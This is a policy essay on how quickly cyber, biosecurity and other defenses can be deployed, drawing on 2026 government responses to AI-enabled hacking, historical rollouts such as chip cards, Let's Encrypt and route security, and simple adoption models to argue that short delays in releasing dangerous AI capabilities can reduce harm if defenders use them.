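An emergency program saves time mainly by shortening the waits between steps. An official can approve a budget in a day instead of a year, a regulator can read trial data as they arrive, and a manufacturer with a guaranteed buyer can start production early. Waits like these probably take up most of an ordinary deployment, so the savings can be large.

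The steps themselves are harder to shorten. A trial needs time to reveal harm, a new factory takes time to build, and its staff need time to learn. The government had paid a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, to hold a plant in Baltimore in reserve, so the capacity was ready in time, but the staff lacked experience. In early 2021, the company spoiled about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by contaminating them with an ingredient of another vaccine. FDA inspectors found that it had not trained its staff properly.

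Authority also has limited use when thousands of independent owners have to act. The FAA could inspect every airline, but no agency could order the world's website owners to replace their certificates, or even knew who they all were.

### After attention fades

Work left unfinished when public worry fades may take many more years. Pilots still have to open the reinforced cockpit door during a flight, so safety advocates wanted a second, lighter barrier in front of it. Congress required one in 2018, but only on newly built airliners. The FAA finished its rule in 2023, gave manufacturers and airlines until August 2025 to comply, and then allowed them about another year. The barrier took more than seven years to become compulsory on new planes, whereas reinforcing the main door across the whole fleet had taken 19 months.

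Upkeep also suffers after a crisis. The US national stockpile handed out about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Funding for disease surveillance could also lapse. UA.News' *White House asks Congress for additional funding for agencies* relays a report in The Hill that the CDC's pandemic money for this work will run out in early January 2027. The White House has asked for an extra $70 million a year in a stopgap budget that Congress must pass by December 11 to avoid a government shutdown.

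### Governments' response to AI hacking in 2026

The year 2026 is a test case in which the warning clearly came before the crisis. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, almost five months before anyone could download a comparable model and more than six months before the PHP emergency. The table lists the main measures that the US government and its allies took at least partly in response to AI hacking.

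| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| June 10 | Three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws | US federal civilian agencies, by December 7 |
| June 16 | Matching rules for cloud services | Cloud companies in the federal approval program, by December 7 |
| June 22 | Five Eyes call to action | Nobody |
| July | Gold Eagle, which coordinates the search for flaws in infrastructure | No duty announced |
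| November | Four bills in the House of Representatives | Nobody unless they pass |
| November 25 | Hiring drive at CISA | CISA itself |
| November 30 | CISA alert on AI hacking tools | Nobody |

CISA's binding June directive sorts flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. If all four are true, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies can put off less dangerous flaws, which is a sensible use of scarce staff.

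The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the directive doesn't cover flaws without a patch. But the directive gave agencies 180 days, until December 7, to adopt the new deadlines. That is eight months after Anthropic's announcement and 14 weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, chose the same date.

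Mythos Preview may not have caused even this directive. CISA (2026) mentioned that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack, but the directive also merged two older ones, and CISA might have issued it anyway.

On June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement about frontier models that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 67 days later, so the forecast was accurate and early enough to act on.

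ABA Banking Journal's *‘Five Eyes’ nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026) reports that the agencies advised organizations to cut unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents. In Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI*, an executive at the security company Check Point objects that such warnings offer organizations little guidance or support. His company sells that support. The advice was specific enough to follow, but a utility with three technicians and no spare money could do little more after the statement than before it.

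Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the statement as an admission that governments could no longer keep such capabilities from criminals, and urged governments to focus on tightening security. The US government was also trying restriction, and earlier that month had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos models.

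CISA, which had to carry out much of the American response, was short of people because the administration had shrunk it in 2025. About 1,000 employees, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said CISA probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

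On November 25, after the attacks, the White House announced that CISA had waived its hiring limits. The agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Six days earlier, senators had heard that CISA was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. Even if none of the 600 hires were already included in that count, the agency would remain almost 400 short. Vetting and training recruits also still takes months, even with the limits waived.

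OpenAI had promised defenders $1 billion in credits, but the administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 posts. At a hearing on November 19, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the cuts would end the program that warned states in July about the threat to water systems. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, declined to say whether he would ask for more money. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that he argued spending doesn't automatically bring security. That is true in general, but it is a weak reason to cut a warning service that utilities used four months before the hearing.

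**Legislation.** Congress extended the law that encourages companies to share information about attacks, but only until December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In 2022, Congress ordered a rule requiring infrastructure operators to report serious incidents, and it was still unfinished on September 10, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). The four November bills would, among other things, create a board to investigate major attacks and a pilot program to recruit AI experts. The board could not regulate or enforce anything, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

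### What changed after October

The October attacks caused far more alarm than anything in June. Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* reports that Japan declared a "cyber-security state of emergency". In the United States, the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture disclosed breaches within a few weeks, though Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) doesn't show that AI played a part in every breach.

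In its alert of November 30, CISA told organizations to reduce their exposure to the internet, patch the riskiest flaws, strengthen logins, watch for intruders and rehearse their response. Most of this advice had been in the Five Eyes statement five months earlier. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency as saying that the new tools let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but don't change their tactics or the flaws they target. In the summer, the people and organizations needed to carry out the advice were missing.

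Trained people then became the bottleneck in the private sector too. Reuters surveyed 16 companies in incident response, technology and insurance, and most reported large increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 alone as it had from January to June, even though they needed help urgently and could pay for it. These companies benefit from a sense of emergency, but a company that turns away business probably does lack staff.

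CISA's own planning was slower. As of October 26, it had a new strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026). The White House gave no completion date for its November reorganization of cybersecurity teams, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

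It is too early to judge what the November measures will achieve. Up to October, though, an accurate public warning from five governments had led mostly to advice.

### Mobilization that begins after the harm

Skeptics can object that the speed a crisis brings doesn't help if the crisis has to happen first. Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, after more than 80,000 Americans had died of Covid-19. Airliners kept flimsy cockpit doors through decades of hijackings, and the doors were strengthened only after the attacks of 2001.

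This matters a lot for a delay window, because most misuse of a restricted capability begins only after the window closes. In the earlier example, the defense's warning time and delay window total 11 months, and an ordinary rollout takes 36 months. Suppose an emergency program could finish the same rollout in 12 months but starts only when serious attacks do, two months after the capability becomes public.

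| When the rollout starts | Pace | When it finishes, counted from public release |
|---|---|---|
| At the forecast | Ordinary, 36 months | 25 months after |
| At the first serious attacks | Emergency, 12 months | 14 months after |
| At the forecast | Emergency, 12 months | 1 month after |

A rollout at crisis speed still finishes 11 months earlier than an ordinary rollout that starts on time. But it can't prevent the attacks that trigger it, and the same program would finish another 13 months earlier if it started when the forecast was made.

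Some defenses have been deployed before a crisis. Before 2000, governments and companies fixed software that could fail because it stored only the last two digits of the year. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on these repairs at about $100 billion. The repairs had an indisputable deadline, which forecasts of AI capabilities don't provide. In 2026, Mozilla and other partners in Project Glasswing used an AI model's findings to fix flaws in their own products months before a comparable open model existed. They had specific findings and the power to act on them, whereas most recipients of the Five Eyes statement had only a general warning.

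Smaller harms can also prompt people to deploy defenses before larger ones occur. The water attacks of July 2026, for example, led to new grants and a federal pilot program within weeks. Hacking may often provide such warnings, because attacks vary so much in size. An engineered pandemic might come without one, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

### Remembering the successes

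People who argue from past emergencies usually pick the vaccines because they worked, but a fairer sample would include the search for an HIV vaccine. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since had decades of public alarm and billions of dollars, but there is still no vaccine because the scientific problem turned out to be much harder.

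Selection therefore makes emergency programs look faster and more reliable than they are. We know from the eleven months that such a pace is possible under good conditions, but not how often a program will achieve it. Including Heartbleed and Covid testing reduces the bias a little, but four episodes chosen as illustrations can't be used to estimate a success rate. The 2026 response deserves more weight than any of them as a guide to the next AI threat, because it is relevant however it turns out.

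The bias can also work in the opposite direction. When an early mobilization prevents a disaster, there is nothing dramatic to remember. Many people later dismissed the year 2000 computer repairs as a waste because so little had gone wrong. Some fast, successful deployments have probably been forgotten for this reason, but nobody knows how many.

Operation Warp Speed had almost unlimited money and the whole country's attention, but only two of its six main vaccine candidates reached Americans by the end of 2020. Nobody knew in advance which would succeed. The FDA authorized Pfizer's and Moderna's in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorized the one from Sanofi and GSK, or AstraZeneca's, which Britain was already using by January 2021.

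## Why some defenses deploy in weeks and others in decades

Crises speed up some deployments much more than others, but even in ordinary times, the seven defenses take anywhere from days to more than a decade to deploy.

| Defense | Slowest step | Who must act | Who pays, and who benefits | Uses existing equipment? | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws | Checking fixes | One maker per product | Maker; its users | Yes | 6 weeks for well-supported products |
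| Patching operational technology | Waiting for a visit or shutdown | Tens of thousands of operators | Operator; its customers | Yes, if the maker still supports it | Up to 2 years at reactors, over 8 in some towns |
| Post-quantum encryption | Replacing signature checks in old devices | A few browser makers, countless site and device owners | Owners; their users | In browsers, but not in many devices | 10 years, unfinished |
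| Payment checks against fraud | Getting every bank to join | One company, or every bank | Companies and banks; mostly customers | Yes | Days for a call-back rule, 5 years for UK payee names |
| Screening DNA orders | Legislation | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA | DNA companies; everyone | Mostly | 17 years since the first US draft guidance, unfinished |
| Sequencing for new pathogens | Funding | Mainly one federal agency | Taxpayers; everyone | Partly | 2 to 3 years (estimate) |
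| Far-UVC lamps | Trials that count infections | Every building owner | Owner; occupants and their contacts | No | 5 years on one trial, unfinished |

The times in the table are measured between different start and end points, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The table also can't show which disadvantage made a defense slow to deploy, because slow defenses usually have several at once. Comparing rollouts of other technologies helps isolate the causes, because some of those rollouts differ mainly in one respect.

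### Who controls the update

*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used Google's web server logs to measure which browser versions people used. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, according to Frei's announcement of the study, *New Browser Security Paper* (2009). Chrome installed updates without prompting users, while Opera's users had to reinstall the whole program. The shares exclude people who were still on an older major version, so they overstate how many users of each browser had updated.

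Google has since used this control to ship fixes more often, moving Chrome in September 2026 from a new version every four weeks to one every two weeks. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) cites the growing number of fixes, partly due to AI tools, as one reason for shortening the patch gap.

IPv6 had no such central control. Engineers standardized this newer system of internet addresses in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses, but every network had to adopt it separately. About 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 in late 2012 and 10% at the start of 2016. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share first passed half on March 28, 2026, at 50.10%. The share was 73% in France and 10% in Spain. A few carriers serve most people in a typical country, so their decisions may explain much of that difference.

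Browser updates and IPv6 differ in more than control, however. Few networks urgently needed to switch to IPv6, because they could share each old address among many devices. Post-quantum key agreement is a fairer test of how much control matters, because browsers and websites need the same method for the same reason. On the browser side, the method's share of connections to Cloudflare rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). Only about 10% of the servers that hold the sites' content supported it by then.

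Even that 10% was up from less than 1% a year earlier. Cloudflare thinks the rise sped up because the makers of widely used encryption libraries turned the new method on by default. Site owners then got it with a routine upgrade, without having to decide anything about quantum computers. When nobody controls all the machines, the makers of shared components can partly make up for this by changing the defaults.

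### Who bears the loss

Until 2015, banks in the United States usually covered the loss when a shop accepted a counterfeit payment card, so shops had little reason to buy better terminals. Chip cards were much harder to copy because the chip generates a new code for each payment, but banks had to issue the cards and shops had to buy the terminals. According to Riley (2018), in *Credit Card Counterfeit Fraud Plumets After EMV Settles in US Market*, the switch involved almost a billion cards and more than 4 million terminals. He says that banks resisted it for decades and that shops objected to the cost.

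In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from October 1, 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit chip card there. The Federal Reserve reported that chips accounted for about 2% of in-person card payments in 2015, 19% in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 57% in 2018. By 2022 the share was nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to the Kansas City Fed.

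The years of notice seem to have had little effect. In September 2015, a month before the new rule, only 392,000 US stores accepted chip cards. By December 2017, 2.7 million did, or about six in ten, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018). These figures imply that fewer than one store in ten was ready just before the deadline, although others may have been waiting for equipment they had ordered.

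Adoption also brought less protection than the networks had hoped. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, calculated that counterfeit fraud on the debit card networks that traditionally ask for a PIN fell from 3.2 cents per $100 of in-person payments in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it was 9.0 cents in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. In France and Australia, it was about 0.1 cents.

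One likely reason is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes, which many terminals still accepted when a chip didn't work. Encryption will have the same problem if devices keep trusting old root certificates. Liability can make people install a defense quickly, but it doesn't make them remove what the defense was supposed to replace.

### Price and effort

Before 2015, a website owner who wanted to encrypt visitors' connections usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free certificates in September 2015 and automated the whole process. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and by September 2018 it was issuing a million a day.

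The share of web connections that are encrypted rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since, according to Firefox data cited by Let's Encrypt (2025). Willison (2025) puts the share at 39% at the start of 2016, so it had risen by about 10 points before Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates. Free certificates therefore can't explain all of the growth, and Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, says Let's Encrypt "can't claim all the credit". Browser makers were also starting to warn people about unencrypted sites.

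Automation probably mattered at least as much as price. Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for small businesses, built Let's Encrypt into their services, so they could encrypt their customers' sites without customers having to learn what a certificate was. The AI-assisted customer checks proposed for DNA companies could help similarly, because they save reviewers' time as well as money. But even a free, automated and widely praised defense took roughly five years to reach 80%.

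### Equipment that has to wear out

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, first appeared in the 1995 model year. By 2004 it was standard or optional on 7% of US vehicles. Regulators have required it on new light vehicles since September 2011, yet by 2023 that share had reached only 80%. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) projects that it will reach 95% in 2034, 39 years after the feature's introduction and 23 years after the mandate.

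Carmakers introduced automatic emergency braking in 2006, and an estimated 28% of vehicles had it by 2023. The institute predicts that 51% will have it in 2028 and 95% in 2045, again 39 years after its introduction.

Safety features that come only in new cars spread slowly because the fleet is replaced slowly. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) reports that Americans bought about 10 million new passenger cars a year and had about 240 million registered vehicles. Even if every new car had a feature from the first day, equipping the whole fleet would take at least 24 years. At that rate, five months of sales would equip less than 2% of the fleet.

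Replacement may also be getting slower. The average US passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, 10.3% older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council. An earlier forecast reported by Automotive Fleet had stability control reaching 95% of vehicles after 34 years, and the institute now expects it to take 39.

Waiting for old equipment to wear out slows the replacement of cash machines that can't check post-quantum signatures, pump controllers that no longer get patches, and DNA synthesizers without built-in screening. It has little effect on far-UVC lamps in schools or secure gateways for old controllers, because users can add these to what they already have.

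### Benefits that go to others

Networks on the internet announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. They originally had no way to check these announcements, so a mistaken or malicious one could divert other people's traffic. With the main protection, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks reject announcements that don't match.

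Neither part is much use alone. *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025), from APNIC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific, notes that signed records offer little practical protection unless other networks check them. A network that checks them mostly protects the holders of other addresses and its own customers' traffic to those addresses. The first networks to act therefore gained little from their work.

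Adoption has been steady but slow. Signed records covered just over half of routes under the older address system in 2024, after about four years of even growth, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*. Valid routes rose from about 54% of the total in February 2025 to 60.3% in early 2026, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* gives 67% for July.

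DNA companies face a worse version of the same problem because a company that pays for screening gets almost none of the benefit, whereas a care home that installs far-UVC lamps at least protects its own residents.

### China and South Korea

Much of the recent rise in route security came from China. The share of Chinese routes with signed records rose from 4% in April 2026 to 81% by July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The country's internet registry published records for the main carriers in bulk, and one record grew from 69 authorizations to 19,975.

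Such a jump should not have been possible if misplaced benefits were the main obstacle. It was possible partly because the benefits had changed. Address holders who sign now get real protection, because so many large networks reject bad announcements that these rarely reach more than a third of the internet. But that had been true for some time before April. The larger change was probably that one registry and a few very large carriers acted together. Indonesia's coverage also rose quickly, from 66% to 90% in three months of 2025.

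South Korea's near-zero coverage is harder to explain, because the country has advanced networks and a few dominant carriers, and its address holders would get the same protection. North Korea's coverage is 100%, but a mistake during the rollout cut the whole country off the internet, which is a risk of changing everything from one place.

The causes above seem to determine how fast a rollout can go once somebody decides to start it, but they are much less useful for predicting when anyone will decide. Most exposed pump controllers, for example, stayed online for months after the April alert, although disconnecting them is cheap, quick and in the owner's interest. For a defense that one organization could roll out in weeks, the wait for a decision can easily be longer than the rollout.

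### The shape of adoption

New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that hybrid corn had spread this way among American farmers, and faster where it was more profitable. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share of people who have adopted the product by time t, K is the ceiling on that share, b is the speed of adoption and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Adoption takes about 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

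If a defense needs five years for that middle stretch and can eventually reach everyone, b is about 0.88 per year. During a five-month delay, coverage that starts at 5% rises to about 7%, while coverage that starts at 50% rises to about 59%, a gain more than four times as large.

Some defenses level off before they reach full deployment. The share of connections that are encrypted has stayed at around 80% for years, and Let's Encrypt thinks much of the remainder may come from organizations' internal sites. The last part of a rollout can also take longer than everything before it. Side airbags took 10 years to become available on a quarter of US vehicles and another five to reach half, and the institute's earlier forecast, as reported by Automotive Fleet, was that reaching 95% would take 31 years.

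Chip card payments grew unusually fast at first and then slowed, so they did not follow a logistic curve. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of chip payments to other payments would grow by the same factor every year. Instead, it grew about 12-fold from 2015 to 2016, threefold the next year and 1.8-fold the year after. The first jump is exaggerated because the new rule applied to only three months of 2015, but the slowdown is still clear. Chip cards probably started faster than hybrid corn because every shop became liable on the same day, whereas farmers could wait to see how their neighbors' corn did. A deadline can therefore remove much of the slow early stage, when a short delay to AI would otherwise achieve the least.

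### Steps in sequence and steps in parallel

Some steps can't start until another has finished. A regulator can't judge a trial that is still collecting its main results, and a factory can't build to a standard that nobody has written. Other steps are independent of each other, so a technician in Texas can patch a pump without waiting for a technician in Ohio to patch another.

If the sequential steps take S months and the independent work takes W months for a single crew, n crews finish everything in

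T = S + W/n

Take a defense that needs 12 months for a standard and certification, followed by 2,400 crew-months of installation.

| Crews | Standard and certification | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 200 | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 400 | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2,400 | 12 months | 1 month | 13 months |

The first 100 extra crews save a year, but the last 2,000 save only five months. Adding crews speeds up the independent work but doesn't shorten the first 12 months, so no number of crews can finish in less than a year. Money can shorten that period only by letting steps overlap, as it did for the Covid-19 vaccines.

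Adding manufacturers or researchers can speed up only part of the work of deploying far-UVC lamps. One manufacturer would need at least 18 months to make lamps for a tenth of US public school pupils, but four of that size could make them in under five months. Schools that insist on proof that the lamps reduce infections would first have to wait for a trial, which can take years. Researchers who enroll twice as many care homes in a trial record infections about twice as fast, but they would still need at least one winter, when respiratory viruses spread most.

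The formula assumes that new crews are as good as old ones, which is often untrue for open-source software. A maintainer swamped by AI-generated reports has to spend time training new volunteers before they can safely approve changes, so extra help may slow repairs at first.

### What policy can change within a year

Price is probably the easiest cause of delay to change. The founders of Let's Encrypt announced their free certificate service in November 2014 and issued the first certificate ten months later, although their nonprofit had existed since 2013 and an established certificate company vouched for them. A government could fund free DNA screening software or gateways for small utilities on a similar schedule, because these products already exist. Subsidies also help when a defense benefits people other than the buyer, since a DNA company has less reason to avoid screening if it is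 free.

Changing who is liable takes longer if it needs legislation. Britain's reimbursement rule took effect 15 months after Parliament authorized it. Card networks instead changed liability through their own rules, and a government can do something similar through its contracts with suppliers. The change should also take effect soon after it is announced. American shops mostly ignored more than three years' notice, so a shorter period might have made little difference to them, provided that manufacturers could supply enough terminals.

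Central control is hard to create within a year, but a government can look for organizations that already have it. China's registry covered most of the country's routes in under four months. In other fields, the equivalent might be the makers of common encryption software, the contractors that run equipment for small utilities, or the few companies that sell benchtop DNA synthesizers. These organizations need to test their changes and have a way to undo mistakes, because an error in a shared setting affects everyone who uses it.

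Under any policy, 240 million cars or the world's industrial controllers will take more than a year to wear out. A government can require new equipment to accept updates, which will help its owners in the 2030s. For machines already in use, it can pay for early replacement or for protection that can be added without replacing them. Early replacement is expensive, and once it is funded, its pace depends on how many trained installers are available.

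## Whether a short delay is worth having

A short delay can be worth having, although most of the seven defenses take longer to roll out than even the ten-month delay window. A half-finished defense already protects some people, and the delay spares everyone else months of exposure. Its value depends largely on whether defenders are already at work and whether the restriction holds attackers back for longer than it holds back defenders.

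### Resilience first

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that if restricting an AI capability can delay its spread by only a few months, the urgent priority should be resilience, so that society is better prepared when the capability does spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect attempts to prolong the delay to become steadily more intrusive, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that a nuclear bomb requires. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into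 a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They also consider restriction brittle, because one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. A society that had relied on restriction would then have few other defenses. Resilience spreads protection over many systems, so a single failure does less damage.

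This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that a short delay is worthless, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim it does. They grant that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run" and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they were less accommodating and told policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

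The harder question for them is who will build the resilience. They acknowledge that governments have underinvested in it, and they say this is because it requires legislators, agencies and many operators to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. But if resilience is slow to build for this reason, a restriction that a government can impose quickly becomes more useful, at least as a stopgap.

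### The case for stronger restrictions

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that infrastructure operators patch slowly and that an attacker needs only one flaw the defenders overlooked, so resilience may not be enough. If protection has to be nearly complete before it works, it will be years before a government can count on it, and controls on chips and model weights, together with safeguards, may be the only way to prevent a disaster in the meantime.

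Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and value the time it gives for building resilience, though Toner, who thinks controls on any given capability weaken every year, reads their proposal as an attempt to stop the spread indefinitely. The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Toner presses people who advocate nonproliferation, she finds that many want open releases delayed by a year or two while defenders prepare, which is close to her own view. They still disagree about how much control is acceptable. Even a one-year delay would be longer than any of the three delay windows.

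In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the writer Derek Thompson (2026) praises Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of AI with earlier technologies but asks what happens if it is wrong. He argues that an AI system that can build a better one might develop dangerous abilities very quickly, whereas cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Kapoor and Narayanan report that he thinks some of AI's risks are unknown even to its developers and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They complain that he leaves the measures vague.

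The complaint is fair, but Thompson's point about surprise matters for timing. If nobody foresees a capability, defenders get no warning, and the delay is the only time they have to prepare. But surprise also makes restrictions harder to target. A government can't single out a capability nobody has noticed, so it would have to hold back every new frontier model until someone had tested it thoroughly.

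### Managed access and its price

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) take a position between these. They support managed access because it lets defenders find and fix vulnerabilities and distribute patches before attackers get the same tools. In a 2025 report, they proposed that small groups of trusted organizations use frontier models to test and patch software, an arrangement much like Project Glasswing. The report also introduced the broader idea of "differential access", which means shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers.

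They also acknowledge the drawbacks. Holding back a frontier model delays its benefits, possibly including lifesaving ones. Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. Managed access also divides organizations into those that have the best AI and those that don't. Nobody has reliably quantified these drawbacks, so calculating the harm that a delay prevents isn't enough to determine whether the delay is justified. The calculation can still show whether a delay prevents much harm if it ends before defenses are fully deployed.

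### What six more months add

Suppose a defense spreads along a logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at 24 months and a rate of 0.15 a month. Its coverage after t months is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15(t − 24)))

This rollout takes about 29 months to go from 10% to 90%. Suppose also that attacks begin on the day the capability becomes public and continue at a constant rate, that attackers choose targets at random, and that they succeed only against unprotected ones. The total harm still to come is then proportional to the area above the curve from that day onward:

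H(t) = ln(1 + e^(−0.15(t − 24))) / 0.15

H is in months of full exposure. Two months with half of all targets protected count the same as one month with none protected.

| Month in which the capability becomes public | Coverage by then | Coverage added by six more months | Harm still to come (months of full exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 8 points | 18.4 |
| 12 | 14% | 15 points | 13.0 |
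| 18 | 29% | 21 points | 8.3 |
| 24 | 50% | 21 points | 4.6 |

A six-month delay prevents more harm when it comes early, even though it adds less coverage. Moving the release from month 6 to month 12 prevents 5.4 months of full exposure, while moving it from month 18 to month 24 prevents 3.7, because almost everyone is still unprotected in the months that the early delay removes. The early delay adds only 8 percentage points of coverage, compared with 21 for the later one. The later delay also removes a larger share of the remaining harm, 44% compared with 29%.

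Under these assumptions, both delays prevent a lot of harm, even though neither is nearly long enough for the rollout to finish. A delay can therefore be worth having even if defenses are only partly deployed when it ends.

The curve assumes that about 3% of targets are protected at the start and that installation is already under way. A defense that is still waiting for a standard or a trial gains no coverage in six months. A delay can still help it if the work continues, because the rollout will begin six months earlier relative to the attacks.

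### When protection has to be nearly complete

The assumption of random targets is often wrong. An attacker who can tell which DNA companies don't screen will order from one of those, and a skilled hacker can look for the one system that nobody patched. In the extreme case, the defense achieves nothing until it covers 90% of targets, which happens in month 39 on the same curve. If the capability becomes public in month 6, society is fully exposed for 33 months, and a six-month delay reduces this to 27.

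Removing six months of exposure is still a clear gain against frequent small attacks, such as ordinary fraud. For a single catastrophic attack, the value of the delay depends on how much it lowers the chance that the attack happens at all. If attackers would succeed on average once in 100 months of full exposure, the delay lowers the chance of at least one success before month 39 from 28% to 23%. If they would succeed on average once in five months, the chance is over 99% with or without the delay.

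The overlooked-flaw argument is strongest against short delays when there are many capable attackers and even one success is intolerable. In principle it supports a longer restriction, but that restriction would have to delay public release by 33 months, from month 6 to month 39, and no measured window has lasted nearly that long. In such a case, the time may be better used on remedies that limit the damage than on a defense that works only when it is almost complete.

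### Defenses that carry over to the next model

The calculation so far covers a single delay, but each more capable model starts a new one, often before the last has ended. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not yet tell whether the faster pace would last.

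Suppose a restricted model reaches a new level of danger every five months, and each level becomes public five months later. If defenses start rolling out when the first model appears, coverage is about 5% when the first level becomes public, 21% at the third and 54% at the fifth. The five-month delay adds only 3 percentage points of coverage for the first level but 18 for the fifth. Judging by the first delay alone would therefore greatly underestimate the value of later ones.

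A defense deployed during one delay helps later only if it still stops more capable attackers. Call-back rules and respirators should still work. Software patches are less complete protection, because a repaired flaw stays repaired but the next model may find others, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox after Claude Opus 4.6 had searched it. Deepfake detectors lose the most effectiveness. Defenders who expect several delays should therefore prioritize protections that don't depend on the attacker's skill early on.

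Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will demand more control as AI capabilities advance, and that the same reasoning will then apply to whatever powerful technology comes after AI. This is a drawback of repeated delays, but it is also a reason to finish the lasting defenses early, since a society that has them can let later restrictions lapse sooner.

### Delays that nobody uses

In the calculation, a delay prevents harm only because people deploy defenses during it. If nobody does, coverage is no higher when the restriction ends than when it began, and the delay only postpones the harm.

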